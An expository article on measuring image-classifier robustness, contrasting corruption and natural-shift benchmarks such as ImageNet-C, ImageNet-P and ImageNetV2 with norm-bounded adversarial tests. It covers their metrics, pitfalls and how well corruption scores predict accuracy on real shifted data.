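# Distribution-Shift Benchmarks and Norm-Bounded Adversarial Tests as Measures of Model Safety

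## What the two kinds of test measure

Machine-learning models often give a wrong answer when an input changes in a way that would not mislead a person. Researchers measure this weakness in two main ways. A distribution-shift benchmark measures a model's average accuracy under many realistic changes, such as fog, blur or typing errors, or on new data from a different place or time. A norm-bounded adversarial test searches for the most damaging change to each input within a small, mathematically defined region, and measures the share of inputs for which it finds no change that causes a wrong answer.

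For example, an image classifier might correctly label a photograph of a chow chow. When a program adds synthetic fog, the picture looks washed out, but the dog is still plainly a chow chow and the classifier still labels it correctly. A corruption benchmark (a test set of images under fixed, randomly drawn distortions) would count this as a success and average it with thousands of other results. A second program uses the classifier's weights to compute how to change the pixels of the clean photograph. It changes each pixel value by an amount too small to see, until the label flips. An adversarial test would count this as a failure. The same photograph has correctly raised one score and lowered the other.

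The two tests grew out of separate lines of work. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) examined the assumption that a network gives the same answer for all images very close to a given image. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and for every network and sample they tried, they found one that people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The size of the changes alone could not explain the errors. On one small network for handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) caused no errors, while optimised changes averaging 0.058 made the network misclassify every digit.

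Tests on noisy or blurred inputs also have a long history, particularly in speech recognition, but research groups working on images tended to use their own distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, standardised the practice with ImageNet-C, which applies 75 distortions to a well-known collection of photographs. They did this partly to stop researchers from picking distortions that made their own method look good. They also complained that researchers had begun to use "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" as if they meant the same thing.

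### Which changes a test allows

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it encounters later. The benchmarks mostly test covariate shift, which *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) traces back to Shimodaira's work of 2000. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of the correct answer given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, fog changes how a stop sign looks to a car's camera but doesn't change the sign's correct label.

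For an altered copy of a known image, this condition becomes a working assumption that the clean image's label still holds. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption explicitly, and most work on both kinds of test relies on it. The assumption can become doubtful when an image is heavily altered. When Szegedy and colleagues added very strong random noise to handwritten digits, people could hardly read them, but the model's 51% accuracy was still scored against the original labels.

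The perturbation set is the collection of all altered versions of an input that a test allows. For fog it might contain every cloud that a rendering program can produce at a given strength. A norm-bounded test defines the set by size instead. Write the change as a list δ of numbers, one for each pixel value, which the test adds to the image. A norm is a formula for the size of such a list, and two are common:

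- L∞ is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).

The norm bound ε is the largest size that the test permits, and the changes within it form a norm ball around the image.

The choice of norm affects which changes to an image a test allows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1. An L∞ bound of 8/255 lets every number change by up to eight of the 255 steps of brightness. Changing them all by that much can produce a faint pattern over the whole image with an L2 size of about 1.74, which an L2 bound of 1 would exclude. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 produces a glaring speck, which the same L2 bound allows because its L2 size is only 1. The L∞ bound excludes the speck because its L∞ size is also 1, roughly 32 times the limit.

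### One notation for both scores

Let (x, y) be an input and its correct answer, drawn from a test distribution D. Let f be the model and t a change, so that t(x) is the altered input (for noise, t(x) = x + δ). Let c(x, y, t) equal 1 if f(t(x)) = y and 0 otherwise. Average-case accuracy needs a distribution Q over changes, and worst-case accuracy needs only a set S of them:

$$A(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,\big[c(x,y,t)\big]$$

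$$W(S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\min_{t\in S}\,c(x,y,t)\Big]$$

Since c is always 0 or 1, the minimum is 0 if any change in S produces an error. W(S) is therefore the share of inputs the model still gets right under every change in S. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares the same two quantities using a loss, which is high when the model is wrong, so its worst case is a maximum instead of a minimum. A test on a natural-shift dataset, which contains newly collected, unedited data, does not use t. It replaces D with a new distribution and takes the ordinary average.

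When Q draws only from S, the worst-case score cannot exceed the average-case score. For each input, the minimum of c over S is no greater than c for any t in S, so it is no greater than any weighted average of those values. Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality, so W(S) ≤ A(Q). A norm ball also contains the zero change, so W(S) cannot exceed accuracy on clean inputs.

If Q draws from outside S, the guarantee no longer holds. A classifier might withstand every change in a very small norm ball and still fail in thick fog, in which case its worst-case score would be higher than its fog score. Q usually does draw from outside S when a corruption score is compared with a norm-bounded one, because fog changes most pixel values by much more than a typical ε permits.

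Even where the inequality holds, the two scores can be far apart. Suppose a test applies 5 equally likely changes to each of 10 images, and the model gets 45 of the 50 trials right. Its average-case accuracy is 90%. If the five errors fall on five different images, the model is right under every change for only the other five, so its worst-case accuracy is 50%. Worst-case accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed across images, so it can't be calculated from average-case accuracy alone.

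| Where the five errors fall | Average-case accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Lowest accuracy under any single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On five images, each under a different change | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| On five images, all under the same change | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| All on one image | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The usual adversarial score, which Ford and colleagues define, uses the worst change within the bound for each image separately, which gives 50% in the first row. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum outside the probability, as min P(f(x + δ) = y) over all δ within the bound. Taken literally, that expression picks one δ for the entire test set, which would give 90%. The last column is included to prevent that misreading.

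How often a change occurs affects average-case accuracy but not worst-case accuracy. Suppose the harmful change in the second row is heavy fog, and it makes up 1% of the draws instead of 20%. Average-case accuracy rises to 99.5%, while worst-case accuracy stays at 50%. Whether this is a defect of the worst-case score depends on whether anyone can cause the fog on purpose.

Robey and colleagues propose a measure between the two, in which an input fails only if more than a fraction ρ of the changes, weighted by Q, cause an error. With ρ at 20%, all ten images in the first row would pass. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of all three kinds for an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Among images the network classified correctly when clean, uniform random noise of radius 0.03 left the answer correct 97.64% of the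 time, and for 89.82% of the images at least 99% of the noise was harmless. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of optimised attacks, accuracy over the whole test set was 0.0%, so a failing change existed for practically every image, including those that withstood almost all the noise.

### How a test picks the change

The choice of distribution Q affects the result. When Zhang and colleagues raised the noise radius to 0.1, the same network kept its correct answers 61.65% of the time under uniform noise but only 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.24% under Laplace noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend their distribution to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, but nobody knows those frequencies precisely, and they surely differ between a warehouse and a motorway. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) suggests learning a deliberately pessimistic distribution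 where the true one is unknown, which would make the measure more cautious, though still an average.

A worst-case test needs a search and an assumption about what the searcher knows, but no Q. Security researchers use the term "threat model" for a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and may change. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge as headings. In a white-box attack, the searcher has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the model's error. Projected gradient descent, the usual method, takes many small steps in these directions and returns to the norm ball whenever a step leaves it. In a black-box attack, the searcher can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Either search may miss errors, so a measured worst-case accuracy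 is an upper estimate of the true W(S).

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a procedure for altering inputs without regard to the defender's model produces a fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples from it and train on them, however severe the changes are. Optimised changes depend on the model's weights, so retraining the model alters which changes are worst. This dependence separates random from optimised changes more sharply than size does.

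Adversarial training is the attempt to cope with this by repeating the search throughout training. At each step the training program looks for a damaging change to each example under the current weights θ and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss ℓ on the changed example:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{t\in S}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into their training data when *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast way to generate them. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training with projected gradient descent raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.0% to 46.34%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.85% to 83.83%, a large loss for a model that may never be attacked.

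### Two choices, four tests

The tests thus differ in which changes they allow and in how they pick one. These two differences are independent, so combining the options gives four possible tests.

| Changes allowed | Picked at random | Picked by optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Any pixel change inside a norm ball | Random noise of bounded size | Norm-bounded adversarial test |
| Fog or blur | Corruption benchmark | Optimised fog or blur |

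Random-noise tests and adversarial searches can differ only in how they pick the altered images. Ford and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a panda. They added random noise with a typical L2 length of 31.4, and the classifier mistook about 0.1% of the noisy copies for a miniature poodle. A search for the same mistake found it at a distance of 0.189, about 166 times closer to the original, and a search for any mistake found one at 0.024. In their account, both scores describe the same set of points in image space, those the model gets wrong. The average-case score depends on how much of the noise lands in that set, and the worst-case score depends on whether any point in the set lies within ε of the original image. In a space with this many dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the direction of the nearest error, so random sampling can go on for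 a very long time without coming near it.

The bottom row allows the same comparison for weather. ImageNet-C draws its fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which produces a different cloud for each image. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used the same algorithm but optimised its parameters to make the classifier fail, as part of a test suite called ImageNet-UA. In their examples, random fog and snow barely affected the classifier, while the optimised versions produced confident errors. The optimised snowflakes were even fainter than the random ones. So optimisation can also be used outside norm balls, and a model that does well on average in fog may still fail on a particular fog pattern.

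The usual comparison between a corruption benchmark and a norm-bounded attack changes both the kind of perturbation and whether it was optimised against a model. *REVAL* (2025), an evaluation of models that answer questions about images, is typical. All its models held up well under image corruption but lost accuracy on adversarial images, by 41.1% in one case and by between 2% and 5% for models with different image encoders. The models may handle blur better than small pixel changes, but the contrast could equally come from the optimisation, since nobody had optimised the blur. The losses may also have varied between models because *REVAL* computed the adversarial images on a single model and then showed them to the others, so most of the models never faced an attack optimised against their own weights. Testing the models on random noise of the same size as the attack, or on blur optimised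 against each model, would help to tell these explanations apart.

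## How corruption benchmarks are built and scored

ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 kinds of corruption and ran each one on every photograph at five strengths, called severity levels. This produced 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Every altered image keeps the label of its original.

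| Group | Corruptions | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Dim light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, stretching of small regions, enlargement, file compression |

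A network under test may learn from the ImageNet training set and any other pictures, but it should not train on the corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an early version of the work, ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages this and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it. It permits training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise. The restriction exists because people cope well with distortions they have never seen, such as a new photo filter, and the benchmark should measure the same ability in a network. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply one extra corruption per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

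### Choosing the severities

A severity level is a preset value of some parameter, such as the amount of noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the levels to run from "negligible to pulverizing", but the steps do not correspond to any measured loss of visibility. Level 3 of one corruption can therefore be much harder than level 3 of another. AlexNet, the 2012 network used as the benchmark's baseline, misclassified an average of 56.5% of images across the five levels of the brightness corruption and 92.3% across those of impulse noise.

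The same parameter can even have opposite effects on two photographs. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright image but easier to see in a dark one. They propose measuring damage by its visual effect rather than by the parameter value. Their scale uses Visual Information Fidelity, a formula that estimates how much of an image's visual information survives, and runs from 0 for the original to 1 for an image with nothing left to see. They draw parameter values at random, plot a network's accuracy against the damage, and use the area under the curve as its score. They found that ImageNet-C's preset levels covered little of this scale.

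Shen and colleagues also showed 7,718 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to pick one of 16 categories, which gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images. No network matched the participants over the whole range of damage, and the gap was larger than earlier benchmarks had suggested. The area gives equal weight to every degree of damage, which is still a choice, and Shen and colleagues note that a system for the Arctic might need more weight on heavy snow. Their scale also works only for changes to pixel values, so it can't grade a rotation or a warp.

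*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representations, leaves out severity 5, the strongest level of corruption, because the damage often obscures the object. An error on such an image is weak evidence of a flaw in the network, since a person might not recognise the object either. Yet every standard ImageNet-C score counts severity 5 as one of its five terms. Researchers could use human answers like those Shen and colleagues collected to find the point at which the original label stops being a fair standard.

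### Corruption error and its averages

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that network f misclassifies under corruption c at severity s, and let $E^f_{\text{clean}}$ be its error on the original photographs. The corruption error divides the network's total error over the five severities by AlexNet's:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would do. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

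$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c$$

Relative corruption error compares how much accuracy the two networks lose, by subtracting the clean error at each severity:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. Lower is better for all of these figures.

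In an invented example, a network's error rates in fog at the five severities sum to 2.5, an average of 50%, and AlexNet's sum to 4.0. The network's corruption error is 2.5/4.0, or 62.5%. If the clean error rates are 0.24 for the network and 0.435 for AlexNet, the network's added errors sum to 2.5 − 5 × 0.24 = 1.3 and AlexNet's to 4.0 − 5 × 0.435 = 1.825. The relative corruption error is 1.3/1.825, or 71.2%. The network compares less favorably with AlexNet on the relative measure because part of its advantage in fog was already present on clean images.

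The corruption error does not show how the errors are spread across severity levels. The sum of 2.5, which gives a corruption error of 62.5%, could come from errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which rise steadily with severity. It could also come from errors of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, in which case light fog barely affects the network, but it gets every image wrong in the thickest fog.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes some corruptions count more than others in the mCE. One percentage point of error under brightness adds about 1.6 times as much as one point under impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors under brightness. Nobody chose this weighting for its relevance to any application. The weights between groups of corruptions are just as arbitrary, since seven of the 15 corruptions are noise or blur. The mCE is also easy to mistake for an error rate. ResNet-50, a widely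 used network from 2015, has an mCE of 76.7%, but multiplying its corruption errors by AlexNet's published error rates gives an average error of about 61%.

AlexNet's measured errors can differ between studies as well. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, note that research groups have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and they took their AlexNet figures from another group's work. Because AlexNet's error is the denominator in mCE, a different value changes the mCE of an unchanged network. They also report the plain average error, which avoids this problem.

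Relative corruption error ignores how accurate the network is on clean images. A classifier that labeled every image "toucan" would have a relative mCE of zero, since corruption could not make it any worse. The figure can also become very large when a corruption raises AlexNet's error only slightly. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error by only about 17 points, and SqueezeNet, a compact network with similar accuracy on clean images, has a relative corruption error of 229% for that corruption.

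The most widely noticed result of 2019 rests on this relative figure. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared networks trained only on clean ImageNet images:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

The mCE fell by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed, and that better accuracy explained most of the progress on corrupted images.

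That conclusion depends on counting losses in percentage points. By the published figures, AlexNet lost about 35 points of accuracy on average under corruption and ResNet-50 lost about 37. But AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to about 21%, so it kept 37% of its correct answers, while ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to about 39%, so it kept 51%. By this measure, ResNet-50 was more robust. The result is also out of date. ResNeXt-101 already had a much lower relative mCE in the same study, and Shen and colleagues report that by early 2024 DINOv2, a large network that learns from unlabelled images, led the ImageNet-C leaderboard.

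### Counting changes of answer

ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released with ImageNet-C, measures how much a network's predictions change between nearly identical images. A network that is accurate on average can still be unstable in this way, for example by labeling a dog correctly in one video frame and wrongly in the next, though the two frames look the same. The benchmark turns each validation photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten mild changes such as brightening the picture, tilting it, or sliding it sideways one pixel at a time.

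The flip probability is the share of adjacent frames between which the network's answer changes. Take m sequences of n frames each, all under one kind of change p, and let $k_i$ be the number of times that network f changes its answer from one frame to the next in sequence i. Each sequence has n − 1 pairs of adjacent frames, so the flip probability is

$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m\,(n-1)}$$ In the noise sequences each frame carries fresh noise instead of building on the frame before, so the comparison is with the clean first frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and the average over the ten changes is the mean flip rate.

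When the picture gradually changed scale, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer between 15.6% of pairs of adjacent frames, or four to five times on average over a 31-frame sequence. Dividing that percentage by AlexNet's 23.5% gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66% for scale.

The flip rate ignores the correct label, so a network that classifies the dog as a sofa in all 31 frames scores zero, the best possible result. The two benchmarks can also rank networks differently. VGG-19 has a lower mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9% against 72.8%) but a higher mCE (88.9% against 84.7%), so a good result on one benchmark does not replace a test on the other.

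### Failures that the average misses

A model's average accuracy across corruptions can rise while its accuracy falls in the conditions that matter to a particular user. Ford and colleagues trained an image classifier, Inception v3, on pictures with added Gaussian noise and compared it with an ordinarily trained copy. Training with noise raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% over the ImageNet-C corruptions that they could run. At the highest severity, however, it lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6% on fog and from 9.7% to 2.8% on contrast.

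Researchers already compute all 75 error rates, and publishing them would reveal this loss. A failure confined to a few images or one class would still be hidden. For example, if a network always missed children in fog, its fog score might barely change.

How researchers store the images also affects scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. Ford and colleagues compared accuracy on these files with accuracy on the same corruptions applied in memory, without saving. At level 3 of the contrast corruption, the ordinarily trained classifier was right 53.9% of the time in memory and 42.0% on the files.

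Compression changed the comparison between training methods too. Under Gaussian noise, training on noise raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on images corrupted in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the compressed files. A reader could easily overlook which version was used. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) deals with this by listing the in-memory and on-disk versions as separate corruptions.

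Resizing causes a similar problem, because shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels and can smooth away fine noise before the network receives it. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023), whose networks take images of 64 by 64 pixels, therefore used Tiny-ImageNet-C, an edition with corruptions applied at that size, instead of shrinking the full-size files. But the small editions are not a substitute for the large one, since Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in their 2018 version that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger images.

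### When training resembles the test

Data augmentation means altering training images at random so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. It is the obvious way to improve a corruption score, but also the easiest way to break the rule against training on the test corruptions, sometimes by accident. Fischer and Alemi used AutoAugment, a popular collection of learned augmentations, for their work on CIFAR-10. They didn't know that its CIFAR-10 version changes brightness and contrast, which amounts to training on two of the test corruptions. They concluded that their scores should not be compared directly with other published results.

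Removing exact matches between training augmentations and test corruptions may not be enough. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on various simple augmentations, none of which was a blur, and tested them on motion blur. Networks trained on overlaid, shifted copies of a picture still did much better than the baseline, presumably because such copies look blurred.

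To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues passed original and altered pictures through a trained network and recorded how the alteration shifted the values in its last hidden layer, averaged over many pictures. Call this average shift φ(t) for an alteration t. The distance between a set of augmentations and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average shift to the nearest of the sampled augmentations:

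$$d=\min_{a}\big\lVert \phi(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[\phi(c)]\big\rVert$$

They used the nearest sample rather than the average one because even a few similar training examples can help a lot. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

They then built 512 augmentation schemes from nine basic transforms, trained a network with each, and tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise but was only 0.27 for brightness. So resemblance predicts much of the benefit of augmentation, though not for every corruption.

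If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C, as measured by a related distance metric. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They called the resulting set ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar").

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
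|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix (mixed common transforms) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage and fell behind AutoAugment, which it had beaten by almost six points. DeepAugment, which distorts an image's internal representation in another network, kept more than half of its gain when combined with AugMix. The network tested with this combination came already trained with different settings, so augmentation alone does not explain its gains over the ordinary network. Real improvement seems to carry over, but ImageNet-C alone would have greatly overstated it.

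The ordinary network's scores suggest that the new corruptions aren't simply harder. So do the scores of five other networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation, whose errors changed by between +1.1 and −3.4 points. But resemblance between augmentations and corruptions can't fully explain the increases in error. Stylized-ImageNet, a method that repaints training pictures in the styles of other images, had a 3.4-point rise in error although its pictures resemble none of the corruptions. The distance measure can also miss similarities. It placed one new corruption, blue noise, far from ImageNet-C even though the idea behind it is close to impulse noise. Without blue noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, practically the same as the ordinary network's 57.4%.

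Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions the way data is split, with some used for tuning and a dissimilar set held back for the final test. They think the four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 to serve as the held-back set. The proposal makes sense, but it needs a steady supply of new corruptions, because a published set is no longer held back once people tune their methods on it.

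### Corruptions that follow the scene

ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat surface. Its motion blur smears a distant hill as much as a nearby fence, although in a real picture from a moving car the fence would blur more. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth or shape of the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical model. If R(x) is the clean colour at pixel x, A the colour of the fog, d(x) the distance to the object and β the thickness, then the foggy colour is

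$$I(x)=R(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)}+A\left(1-e^{-\beta d(x)}\right)$$

If the fog lets through half the light from an object 10 metres away, it lets through a quarter of the light from one 20 metres away. For photographs without depth measurements, such as those in ImageNet, a separate network estimates the distances. Kar and colleagues set severities by matching each corruption to its flat counterpart using SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, so that level 3 does about the same visible damage in both benchmarks.

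The resulting test set, ImageNet-3DCC, usually ranks networks in the same order as ImageNet-C, but there are exceptions. ANT, which trains on noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible, has a lower mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C but about the same mCE on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helped much more on ImageNet-C's flat corruptions than on ImageNet-3DCC. These results fit what Mintun and colleagues found with entirely different corruptions, which makes it less likely that their result was due to the particular ten they chose.

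The realism of the 3D corruptions is less certain. Kar and colleagues compared their focus effects with versions made in Adobe After Effects, a professional graphics program, and found that a model's errors on the two had a correlation of 0.80. The agreement is good, but both sets of images are synthetic rather than photographs taken with a badly focused lens. Kar and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of corruptions is not exhaustive and that they did not balance the types, so the benchmark's average has the same arbitrary weighting as ImageNet-C's.

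Researchers still use the original corruptions in 2026, often only a few at a time. *SwordBench* runs its main corruption tests on Gaussian and shot noise at severity 4, because only those two lowered accuracy consistently across the networks it examined. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) proposes a way to strengthen the parts of a network that withstand corruption, and uses Gaussian noise and fog to show that robust features become scarcer in deeper layers. It also describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness, so the overlap between training and test that Mintun and colleagues measured is still a problem when comparing new methods on ImageNet-C.

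## Whether a corruption score predicts accuracy on real shifted data

A deployed image classifier rarely meets the distortions of ImageNet-C one at a time. A new camera changes the angle, the lighting and the background together, and a shop in another country may look different in every respect. A corruption score helps the people deploying the classifier only if models that do well on it also do well on photographs that nobody has altered. Researchers check this by running the same models on corrupted images and on natural-shift datasets, of which these four come up most often:

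- ImageNetV2 contains new photographs that researchers gathered by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, so only small details of the selection change.
- ObjectNet changes the scenes in which familiar objects appear.
- ImageNet-R replaces photographs with 30,000 renditions of the same objects, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and embroidery.
- WILDS collects shifts from practical applications, including wildlife cameras in new places, satellite images from later years and tissue slides from another hospital.

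Accuracy drops even on ImageNetV2, the mildest of these shifts. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a loss of 11 to 14 points across a wide range of networks. It also cites a later estimate that the loss shrinks to 3.6 points after correcting for statistical biases in how the dataset was built, so part of the drop may come from the dataset rather than the networks.

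### Effective robustness

Ranking models by accuracy on shifted data mixes up how good a model is in general with how well it copes with the shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues) illustrates this with two imaginary models. Model A gets 80% of ordinary images right and 75% of shifted ones, while Model B gets 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

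To separate the two, they plot many ordinarily trained models on a chart, with accuracy on the standard test set along one axis and accuracy on the shifted set along the other. They convert each accuracy to log odds, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), because the points then lie closest to a straight line. The line gives the shifted accuracy β(a) to expect from a model with ordinary accuracy a:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(a)=m\,\operatorname{logit}(a)+b$$

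Effective robustness is the distance of a model above or below that expectation, where $a_1$ is its ordinary accuracy and $a_2$ its accuracy on the shifted set:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=a_2(f)-\beta\big(a_1(f)\big)$$

Suppose the fitted line has a slope m of 1 and an intercept b of −log 2, which means the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. Model A's odds on ordinary images are 4 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy. It scores 75%, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. Model B's odds on ordinary images are 9 to 1, so the line predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. It scores 76%, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points.

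Of the two, B is still the better choice for the shifted images. Effective robustness is meant for judging training methods, since it shows whether a method did more than raise accuracy in general. Like relative corruption error, it can make a method that damages the model look good. In a comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's error on ordinary photographs from 7.9% to 25.1% and its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 68.6%. The gap between the two errors shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, the smallest in the comparison, even though this network had the highest error on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy without it. They count a method as useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive.

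### Corruption scores compared with natural shifts

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ready-made ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including corruptions, small norm-bounded attacks and seven natural shifts with human-checked labels. They fitted each line to 78 models with no special robustness training. The r² was 1.00 to two decimal places on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. People classify ImageNet and ImageNetV2 photographs about equally well, so a robust model should show no large gap between them, but all 78 models showed one.

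They then took the remaining models and correlated effective robustness on synthetic changes with effective robustness on each natural shift:

| Natural shift | Correlation with average over corruptions | Correlation with average over attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Single video frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Single video frames, YouTube | 0.50 | 0.35 |
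| Worst of neighbouring frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst of neighbouring frames, YouTube | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 0.02 | −0.12 |

A slightly different calculation in the main text gives 0.24 and −0.05 for ImageNetV2. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models. The higher figures for video are of limited use. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the worst ImageNet-Vid frames, but the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training.

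The published scores of individual networks make the weak link easier to see:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy under corruption | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 points |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 points |
| ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.09 points |

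DeepAugment and AugMix together added almost 17 points under corruption but only 0.7 on ImageNetV2. Four ordinarily trained ResNet-50s in the collection range from −0.77 to +0.31, so a gain of 0.7 is within the variation between ordinary training runs.

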